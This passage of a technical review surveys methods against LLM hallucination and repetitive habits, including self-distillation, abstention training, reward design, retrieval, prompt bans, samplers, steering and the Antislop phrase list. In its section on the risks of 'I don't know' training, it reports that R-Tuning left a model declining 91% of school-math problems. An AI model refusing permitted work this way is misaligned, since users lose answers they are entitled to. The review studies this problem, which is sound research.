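η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × (k_new · k_old),

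where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. Once "Greece" overtakes "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is.

This theory predicts the order of the results but not their size. Under it, forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. With the similarities in the table, that product is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 lifelike names, so the identifiers should have done more harm, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

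A learned habit of answering may also contribute. The experiment can't rule this out because it covered only one kind of fact, the country a place is in. Gekhman and colleagues had found that training on unknown facts lowered accuracy even on kinds of question absent from the training set, though by less than half as much. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge.

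*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This could plausibly explain how a name from a fine-tuning example ends up in unrelated answers.

### Learning new facts while protecting old ones

If the damage comes from interference, a developer may be able to prevent it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues use a method called self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher for the later one:

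1. Fine-tune the model for one pass on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.
2. Save a frozen copy as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities drift from the teacher's.

The loss in the last step is

L = L_task + λ × KL(p_teacher ‖ p_model),

where L_task is the ordinary next-token loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues' penalty for keeping goblins out of the default persona also uses KL to hold a model's answers close to an earlier version.

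The two terms conflict on a new fact because the teacher assigns the new answer a low probability. At λ = 1, the model learned new facts about as fast as in ordinary training. Raising λ slowed learning, and lowering it increased forgetting. The timing of the teacher copy also matters, and one saved before the first pass gave poor results, probably because it had not yet learned the format.

The main test used 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and checked the model on other facts that it had known securely. Accuracy on these peaked at about 93% early in training.

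| Training method | Final accuracy on old facts | Final accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary SFT without new facts | 95.8% | – |

Self-distillation reduced the fall from about 15 points to 2 and lowered performance on the new facts only slightly. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Limiting changes to the weights helped much less, because a small change in the weights can still swap one answer for another, whereas the KL penalty acts on the answers directly.

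Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, suits a developer who wants to teach a model a new style or format but no new facts. In the larger models, the researchers had to restrict training further, to one component of those layers.

Leaving new facts out of the training data can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the small model only on facts it already recalled reliably, its accuracy on facts it could barely recall fell from about 16% to 5%. After ordinary SFT on the full mixture, that accuracy was about 14%.

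They also tried the methods on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers that mixes facts with other content. This required no sorting of the training examples. Accuracy on facts the model had known was 79.5% after ordinary SFT and 85.2% after self-distillation. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's answers about as highly as the SFT model's.

This result is weaker than the first. The test had 229 questions, so the gap is about 13 answers. Ordinary SFT reached 86.9% after its third pass, higher than self-distillation or attention-only training reached at any point, then dropped sharply. Stopping after the third pass would also have protected the facts, though the judge rated its answers highest after the fourth. Self-distillation is most useful when a model must learn new facts that early stopping would leave unlearned.

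### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Protecting old knowledge doesn't help with questions the model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues kept such questions in the training set but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

Across all test questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong ones from 57.0% to 22.4%. The model lost one right answer for about every five wrong ones it avoided. Longer training also did less harm. After 50 passes, the model answered slightly fewer questions, but 61.8% of its answers were still right.

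This remedy may teach a model to decline too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version called R-Tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. After training on general-knowledge questions, the model declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

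Ordinary SFT on the correct answers was nearly as destructive. The model then solved 16.3% of the problems and, because it declined none, got the rest wrong.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Reinforcement learning does not need a label saying which questions the model should decline. The developer sets a reward for each outcome, and the model learns when to take the risk. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns *a* and a wrong answer loses L, a guess with a probability *p* of being right earns

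p − L(1 − p)

on average. Guessing pays when this is more than *a*, which means when

p > (a + L)/(1 + L).

Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The model should therefore answer if declining earns 0, but decline if declining earns 0.5. If a wrong answer loses 3 instead, guessing earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline even if declining earns 0.

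| Reward for "I don't know" | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |

The first row shows the common practice of rewarding right answers and treating everything else as a failure. Under this practice, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, the best policy is always to guess. *TIAR* (2026) describes a rule that lets the user choose a risk score *t* and sets the reward for declining at 2*t* − 1. If a wrong answer is penalised by 1, guessing is the better choice only when the model's confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the reward for declining would be 0.8.

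Wei and colleagues used the middle row, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In a group of four answers where one is "I don't know", that answer has an advantage of +1.73 if the other three are wrong and −1.73 if they are right. The model therefore learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right, without anyone sorting the questions first.

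The researchers trained on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested on that and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval:

| Method | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| RL, declining scored as wrong | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
| RL, declining scored above wrong | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

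The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the reward differs. Scoring a wrong answer below "I don't know" cut wrong answers by about two-thirds and lowered right answers by 5.7 points. Right answers were only 1.1 points lower than before training. R-Tuning declined nearly as often but kept far fewer right answers, so the reward also taught the model to choose better which questions to decline. A Qwen model of similar size lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. The Llama model trained with this reward solved 84.6% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than before.

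The same study allows a rough comparison with retrieval. Giving documents to the untrained Llama model raised its right answers to 37.7%, but it declined to answer less often and its wrong answers stayed at 54.1%. Retrieval reduced Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. For both models, training reduced wrong answers far more than retrieval did, while retrieval added more right ones. With both, Llama gave 18.8% wrong answers and 44.4% right, better on both counts than with either method alone.

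On CRAG with retrieval, raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers, as expected, from 19.4% to 15.8%. It also reduced right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%, so the model lost more right answers than it avoided wrong ones. A doctor checking a dose would probably accept that trade-off, but someone playing a trivia game would not. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate values reduced wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

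The threshold formula is only a guide to what GRPO will do, because dividing by the standard deviation removes information about the size of the reward. If the other three answers in a group are wrong, "I don't know" has an advantage of 1.73 whether it earns 0.5 or −0.5. Many groups are like this early in training, when a model gets few hard questions right. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can then leave a model stuck declining too often, which stops its accuracy from improving and sometimes lowers it. Wei and colleagues did not have this problem with the same rewards, so a developer would have to watch for it in each training run.

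All these tests use short questions with one checkable answer, but a long answer can contain both right and wrong claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses retrieval to check the claims during training and penalises an answer that contains any incorrect content. This method reduced hallucination more than the others in the paper, and models began to acknowledge uncertainty about particular facts. Training towards a judge model's general preferences, by contrast, increased hallucination in long answers. Preference training can therefore add or remove false statements, depending on whether the judge checks the facts.

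Fine-tuning can also teach a model when to answer "I don't know". *TIAR* describes earlier work that did this by collecting several answers to each question and using preference training.

### Training a model to resist misleading documents

Retrieval can introduce false statements if the search returns the wrong document, such as an old report or one from a company with a similar name. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to handle such errors. Each of their 1,653 examples contained a question, a document with the right answer, a plausible but fictitious document, and a reference answer written only from the correct document. They put both documents in the prompt and trained the model to produce the reference answer.

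Training took only 20 steps of 64 examples each, about one pass through the data. Accuracy on the roughly 165 test examples rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, as errors fell from 38 to 3. GPT-4o, which graded the answers, also rated the trained model's answers as more helpful and more detailed.

Labelling the documents with XML-style tags did not improve on this. With the tags, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 78.79% to 96.97%. The choice of format made little difference before or after fine-tuning.

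The test may overstate how well the method works, because its fictitious documents came from the same collection as those used in training. A model could score well by learning to recognise how such documents are written, which would not help with a genuine report that is three years old. Every example also included a document with the right answer, so the model never had to decline to answer because both documents were useless. Within those limits, the result shows that retrieval supplies facts the weights don't contain, and fine-tuning teaches the model which of the retrieved facts to use.

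### Hallucination rates in current models

Published hallucination rates for the newest models vary widely, partly because they measure different things. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it failed to answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

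Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by November Google's model had a rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, a rate of 86% means 43 wrong answers and a rate of 4.2% means about two.

OpenAI has also published error rates per claim and per response. According to Aigazine, a news site, the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are much easier than questions chosen to find the limits of a model's knowledge. The share of wrong claims had earlier risen from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking.

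claimer-org's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged a factual error. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only a test on user-flagged cases, as does the one in the GPT-5.6 card. Users flag conversations because something went wrong, so the error rate in these cases is a poor measure of how often errors occur in ordinary use.

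A newer model is not always better. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, developers complained that it hallucinated more, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because successive models differ in many ways at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained the two models with methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra, and credits those methods with gains in factuality, coding and computer use together. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the training data for GPT-5.2 only as a mixture of public information and material from partners, users, trainers and researchers. A lower rate could come from more knowledge, longer reasoning, a different reward, or even a fix that leaves the weights unchanged, such as the answer-twice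 check that Kalai and colleagues tested.

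## Instructions, retrieval and steering at inference time

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the text it reads, how it samples tokens, or its activations as it runs. These fixes are the obvious choice when the model's weights did not cause the problem, as with xAI's chatbot Grok.

### When the prompt is the fault

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated topics on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the statistics of Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered the question, then added a discussion of attacks on white farmers.

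xAI's statement put the cause at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, when an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), and said that whoever made it had got round the review process for prompts. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as IT-Online reported.

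This is xAI's own account, but the timing supports it. 404 Media described the outbursts as lasting a few hours, and a behavior stored in the weights would not appear and disappear within a day. Correcting the prompt was the right repair, because a retrained Grok would probably have made the same remarks given the same instruction.

### Telling a model what to leave out

An instruction in the prompt can often keep a topic out of a model's answers. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026), two open models played Taboo in Italian, a game in which players describe a word without using certain forbidden words. Gemma 3, a small Google model, obeyed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words and in 91.2% when the prompt listed them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it did not.

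The software does not enforce such an instruction. It is more text for the model to read, and it works only by shifting the logits, so it can lose to a strong preference. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to reply in exactly one word, first freely and then with an instruction not to use the natural answer. If P₀ is the probability of that answer without the ban, the chance that the model used it despite the ban was roughly

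1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀)).

The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have chosen and 45% for one it was certain to choose. The measured rates were 5% for P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for P₀ of 0.8 or more.

One-word answers make this a harsh test because the model has no good reply left once "Paris" is forbidden. A writer told to avoid goblins can pick another metaphor. But a long answer has many places where a goblin could appear, and these small risks add up.

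Naming a forbidden word can also make the model more likely to use it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed (170 of the 2,500 prompts tested), compared with 13% of those where it worked. In most failures, the instruction lowered the probability too little or barely changed it. Rana suggests banning a category ("do not mention any cities") so that the prompt doesn't have to contain the word, but did not test this. OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex listed the banned creatures by name.

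Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for the same effect, with up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the ban and the point of measurement. The forbidden word became more probable after the ban, most of all when the text in between was on a related topic. Their main measure compares each case with the longest gaps, not with a prompt that never mentions the word, so some of the rise may reflect models' tendency to repeat recent words. The nine included old models such as GPT-2, and the newest, gpt-oss-20b, showed little or no rebound.

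Banning a word may remove it from the text but leave its theme. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers could still detect a banned concept when the model avoided naming it, and the text stayed closer in meaning to that concept than text written without any ban. In their example, a kitchen described without knives still has cutting boards and chopping. For a habit such as the lighthouse stories, a list of banned words could therefore reduce the count of those words to zero but leave much the same story.

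*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that models that obey single constraints fail when many apply together. One constraint was to write without a given letter. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke it 566 times while attempting the task, and GPT-5.5 only 8 times. GPT-5.5 failed another 50 times by using the letter while explaining that the task was impossible.

Models can also stop following instructions during a conversation. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measured how often a model could restate a constraint it had broken. With Claude Opus as the judge, this happened under pressure from the user in 75.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.9% with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates were 98.7% and 42.1%. Because the rates differ so much between judges, the order of the models is more informative than the rates.

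### Penalties for repetition

A repetition penalty acts on the logits directly. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the rule behind two common settings:

new logit = old logit − count × frequency penalty − presence penalty (if count > 0),

where the count is how often the token has already occurred in the answer. Suppose a model is stuck on "very". The next token is either "very", with a logit of 5, or "old", with a logit of 3, and the frequency penalty is 0.5.

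| Earlier uses of "very" | Its logit after the penalty | Chance of another "very" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 88% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 8 | 1 | 12% |

The penalty soon ends the loop, but it doesn't change how often the model in the earlier example names the lighthouse keeper Elias. When the model first chooses the name, it has not yet occurred in the story, so its count and penalty are zero, and each new request restarts the count. The share therefore stays at 84% at any setting. Within a story, the penalty is even counterproductive, because it discourages the model from repeating a name that should stay the same.

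Real loops are harder to stop than the table suggests, because the repeated text becomes more probable with each repetition. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that ordinary sampling settings can then make a loop impossible to leave. Top-p at 0.9 discards every alternative once the repeated token reaches a probability of 90%. In tests on eleven open models, this happened throughout the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the repeated passages. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the threshold. Subtracting at most 2 from the repeated token's logit, for example, raises it from 90% to 98.5%, and the token's probability may be higher than that deep in a loop. Even the frequency penalty has a maximum in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, because by default it counts only the last 64 tokens.

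Raising the penalties causes other problems. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes settings so strong that the model can no longer use spaces and full stops. It also describes a cycle in which one token repeats until its penalty grows too large, and the sampler then picks another token to repeat.

DRY, the sampler that blocks word-for-word repeats, is more selective. It penalises a token only if the token would extend a passage that already occurs in the text, by

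0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

at the default settings, where M is the length of the match in tokens. A match of 4 tokens costs 2.45 and a match of 10 costs about 70, which no preference survives. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, measured how often a model extended an earlier passage of at least four tokens. Across 16,566 answers from three small models, DRY cut the rate from 12.4% to 6.5%. Random changes to the logits, made equally often, left it at 12.1%.

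To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. These marks are frequent in structured text such as lists and data records, where loops are also most common. Chen and Wang found that DRY failed to break 61% of locked loops when the longest stretch between such marks was six tokens, but only 0.2% when it was eight. They added a term that counts how often the same continuation has occurred, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 structured answers from five models, this reduced loops from 167 to 34, and none of the 34 ran to the length limit.

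The two papers report different effects of DRY on accuracy. Weidmann and colleagues saw no loss on school mathematics with Llama 3 70B, while Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on two mathematics tests with smaller models. Worked solutions repeat expressions for good reasons, and a larger model may be better able to rephrase them. Chen and Wang's counting term, used alone, kept the accuracy of the default sampler, and one of the 1,800 answers still ran to the limit.

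### Cutting off loops in reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering are prone to repeating paragraphs with small variations. DRY can miss these repeats because it looks for exact matches. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted a paragraph as repetitive if a separate model rated its meaning as almost identical to that of an earlier one. By this measure, repetition made up more than 55% of the tokens that three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models wrote on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, when the software always chose the most likely token.

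Comparing every paragraph with all earlier ones is too slow to do during generation. Xie and colleagues found a shortcut. The model's internal state at the blank line after each paragraph differs between normal reasoning and a loop, and a simple linear classifier can tell the two apart, with an accuracy of about 90% or more in most of their tests. Their tool, WordSaladChopper, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the internal state at the end of each paragraph.
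2. When it flags two paragraphs in a row, cut the text off there.
3. Add a short prompt asking the model to finish, with a fixed allowance of tokens.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting alone reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 89.76% to 78.24%, and the last step, letting the model finish, brought it back to 89.69%. On GPQA-Diamond, the tool shortened this model's answers by 54% when the software always chose the most likely token, but accuracy fell by 2.5 points. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, loops were rarer, and the tool shortened answers by 14% with no loss of accuracy. A frequency penalty lowered accuracy far more, from 90.8% to 43.8% on a harder mathematics test.

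Each model needs its own classifier, and some answers fell back into a loop after the cut. Xie and colleagues call the models "self-aware" of their loops, but their evidence is only that a classifier can detect a loop from a model's internal state, and the models themselves rarely stop looping.

### Supplying documents

Retrieval addresses a different problem, missing facts. In OpenAI's tests on FActScore, which checks the claims in generated biographies, GPT-5 with reasoning got 3.7% of claims wrong without web access and 1.0% with it. The older o3 improved from 24.2% to 5.7%. References are harder to get right from memory. GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong offline, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress.

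Search engines also return passages that are on the topic but lack the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such a passage is by telling a model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is

1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE".

They then put a passage with an effect above 0.8 next to one that did contain the answer. Accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points across seven models. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. In one case the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". One passage gave the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The other described the idea that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception, but a small Falcon model still gave that film as its answer.

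Better search does not remove the problem. When Amiraz and colleagues added a second ranking step, the irrelevant passages that still reached the top were more misleading on average, since a passage that two rankers wrongly score as relevant is likely to mislead the model as well. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions paired with highly distracting passages, which raised its accuracy on similar questions from 40.3% to 49.4%. Most of the gain came when no passage contained the answer and the model had to rely on its own knowledge. Training on ordinary retrieved passages raised accuracy only to 46.9%, though it gave slightly better results when the answer was in the prompt.

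Training is not a reliable fix here either. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, the tested models gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Fine-tuning the open model Mistral 3 with information about whether the text was sufficient made it decline more often, but it also gave fewer correct answers. Leaving the main model unchanged and adding a small second model worked better. The second model used the main model's confidence and a judgement of whether the text was sufficient to decide whether to let the answer through. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Declining whenever the text was insufficient would have lost many correct answers, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly.

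For habits, retrieval has little to offer. No document is missing when a model names its lighthouse keeper Elias.

### Comparing layers

Sometimes the model has learned the right fact and a popular association outweighs it. Contrastive decoding tries to bring the fact forward by comparing two sets of predictions. *DoLa* (2023) takes both from the same model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can convert the internal state after any layer into probabilities for the next token. DoLa scores each plausible token by

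log(probability after the last layer / probability after an earlier layer),

on the theory that factual knowledge shows up mainly in the later layers, while common word patterns are there from early on.

For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington State might give Seattle a probability of 40% after an early layer and 50% after the last, while Olympia rises from 5% to 40% (these figures are invented). Ordinary sampling favours Seattle, which is wrong. Dividing each city's final probability by its earlier one gives 1.25 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia. Rescaling these ratios to add up to 1 gives Olympia 86%.

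DoLa made models in the LLaMA family more truthful and slowed them only slightly. But a rise in an answer's probability in the late layers doesn't reliably indicate that the answer is true. In Rana's experiments, the natural answers emerged only in the last six of Qwen's 28 layers, for surreal prompts and idioms as well as factual prompts. A false association that the model has learned well could emerge in the same way, and DoLa's comparison between layers would then strengthen it.

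An older form of contrastive decoding compares a large model with a small one. In Weidmann and colleagues' tests of loops, it raised the rate of repeated passages from 12.4% to 14.5%.

### Pushing the internal state

Activation steering intervenes earlier, before the model has computed any logits. Researchers find a direction in the internal state that corresponds to a concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder like the one Goodfire used on preference data. At each token they add a multiple of it:

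h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d,

where h is the state, ‖h‖ its length, d the direction and α the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With d = (0, 1) and α = −0.2, the new state is (3, 3).

Candussio and colleagues tried this on the Taboo cards, without telling the model which words to avoid, and compared it with two ways of blocking tokens. These are the shares of Gemma's descriptions that obeyed the rules:

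| Method | Valid descriptions |
|---|---|
| No mention of the forbidden words | 34.0% |
| Steering away from them | 55.7% |
| Listing them in the prompt | 91.2% |
| Backing up when one appears | 96.4% |
| Blocking their tokens in advance | 98.5% |

Steering was by far the weakest remedy. A judge model found the steered descriptions the easiest to guess, which Candussio and colleagues attribute to the model keeping its associations with the forbidden ideas. Rule-breaking could also explain the result, since 44% of the steered descriptions broke the rules and a forbidden word usually makes a description much easier to guess.

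How much steering reduces false statements depends on the kind of question. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested steering on 16 models, using questions that have no valid answer. At each model's best steering strength, hallucination fell by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in programming, but only 0.4 in factual questions, where only 4 of the 16 models improved.

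Steering changes the model's activations at every token, whether or not the unwanted concept was about to appear, and it also affects anything else that shares the steering direction. It can create the kind of irrelevant content it might be meant to remove, as it did with "Golden Gate Claude".

### Asking the model to check itself

Another approach is to have the model review its own answer, but whether this works depends on how the error arose. Suppose a model answers a question twice and keeps the answer only if both attempts agree. If it is guessing a birthday evenly among 365 dates, two wrong guesses match less than 0.3% of the time, so the check removes nearly all of them. If it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, both attempts give that answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The invented packages that recurred in all ten of Spracklen and colleagues' reruns would pass this check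 every time.

A critique by the same model has the same weakness, because the weights that generated the false claim also generate the critique. Web search adds new information, and in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) it improved models' ability to detect, locate and correct hallucinations. Strong models gained little and weaker ones gained more, but some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

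Self-correction can even teach a model errors if developers later train on it. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a model that writes "Mount Everest is in Arizona", retracts it and then answers correctly is rewarded for the whole text, including the false claim. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, followed such claims through the training of six open models. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the model picked it before and after training. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false claims from questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the claim made almost no difference. The models also became 7.23 points less likely to abstain on these claims.

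The probability of writing the false claim in reply to the original question rose, as did the probability of picking it from a list. The effect on ordinary answers may still be smaller, because picking a false option is different from volunteering it. Having a model review its answer can correct that answer, but training on the resulting text without filtering it can make the model's later answers slightly worse.

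### Speed, cost and reach

The practical case for these fixes is strong. Anyone who runs a model can edit a prompt in minutes and undo the change just as quickly, whereas GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the cause of the goblins. Retrieval also suits facts that change, such as prices, office-holders and new software, because a document updated in the morning is available that afternoon, which no retraining schedule can match.

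Being able to change a prompt quickly is also a risk. Altering Grok's prompt took no longer than restoring it, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed a similar unauthorised change for another incident that February.

These fixes also add to the cost or running time of every call. OpenAI charges for input tokens as well as output tokens, so a 400-token list of banned phrases adds 400 million tokens over a million requests. Retrieved passages are usually longer still, and answering twice doubles the output. Samplers add less overhead, with DRY increasing running time by less than 3% even with very long texts.

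Inference-time fixes also aren't stored in a model's weights, so they can be lost when the model is run elsewhere. Llama.cpp, ExLlamaV2 and text-generation-webui include DRY, but for vLLM, another widely used program for running models, Weidmann and colleagues could point only to requests to add it. The same model may therefore get stuck repeating itself in one program and not in another. System prompts have the same limitation, since someone who downloads an open model and runs it without the system prompt gets the habits the prompt was suppressing.

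## Overused phrases: the same list enforced by decoding and by training

*Antislop* (Paech et al., ICLR 2026) is the most direct comparison of decoding with training as ways to correct habits. It lists a model's overused phrases and tests four ways of suppressing them, two during generation and two through training.

### Making the list

Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 texts from writing prompts posted on Reddit. They divided the frequency of each word, word pair and three-word phrase in these texts by its frequency in human writing to get an over-representation ratio. The human frequencies came from a word-frequency library for single words, and from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books for phrases. They dropped common words such as "against" and "his", so "heart hammered against his ribs" counted as "heart hammered ribs".

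In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs". The software automatically lists the most overused entries. A 2,000-item list contains 1,000 words, 500 word pairs and 500 three-word phrases.

Many of the overused words are ordinary. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of 67 models, and "nodded" for 73.1%. Novelists need both words, so a good remedy should make them less frequent without banning them.

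### Banning tokens and banning phrases

The simplest way to enforce the list is to ban the first token of every entry by subtracting 100 from its logit. If the list contains "catatonic", which a model writes as the tokens "cat" and "atonic", the ban also removes every other word that begins with the token "cat". With thousands of entries, the model loses much of its vocabulary.

The Antislop sampler waits until the whole word or phrase has appeared:

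1. After each new token, it checks the text for a complete entry from the list.
2. If it finds one, it goes back to the entry's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It discards improbable tokens using min-p and draws again.

If the draw returns the same token, the sampler keeps the phrase, which prevents an endless loop and allows a banned word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model has written "The art of". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only 5% as likely, below a min-p threshold of 10%, so "Tapestry" stays. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of listed phrases in ordinary stories but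 still allowed them when the prompt required them.

The sampler can also match patterns in which some words vary. It eliminated the construction "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model that had overused it.

Going back and redrawing takes time, and with a long list it can happen hundreds of times in one text. A list of 1,000 items cut throughput by 69%, so generating the same text took about three times as long on the same hardware. A list of 8,000 cut throughput by 96%, so it took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because few users need such long lists and tighter integration with the generation software would be faster.

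### Training on a single token

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) avoids this delay by training the model to choose other words on its own. The sampler supplies the training data. Each time it finds a banned phrase, it saves the text up to that point, the phrase's first token, and several plausible alternatives to that token. In one example, the text is a request for a story followed by "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The pipeline discards a case if no alternative is plausible enough, according to Paech's documentation for the software, *Auto-Antislop*.

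The loss has three terms. The first raises the alternatives above the rejected token. If y_c and y_r are the logits of a chosen token and the rejected one, the gap is Δ_c = y_c − y_r and the loss is

L_pref = Σ w_c × log(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c.

m is the margin by which each chosen token should win. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to between 0 and 1, so a token that has reached the margin no longer contributes.

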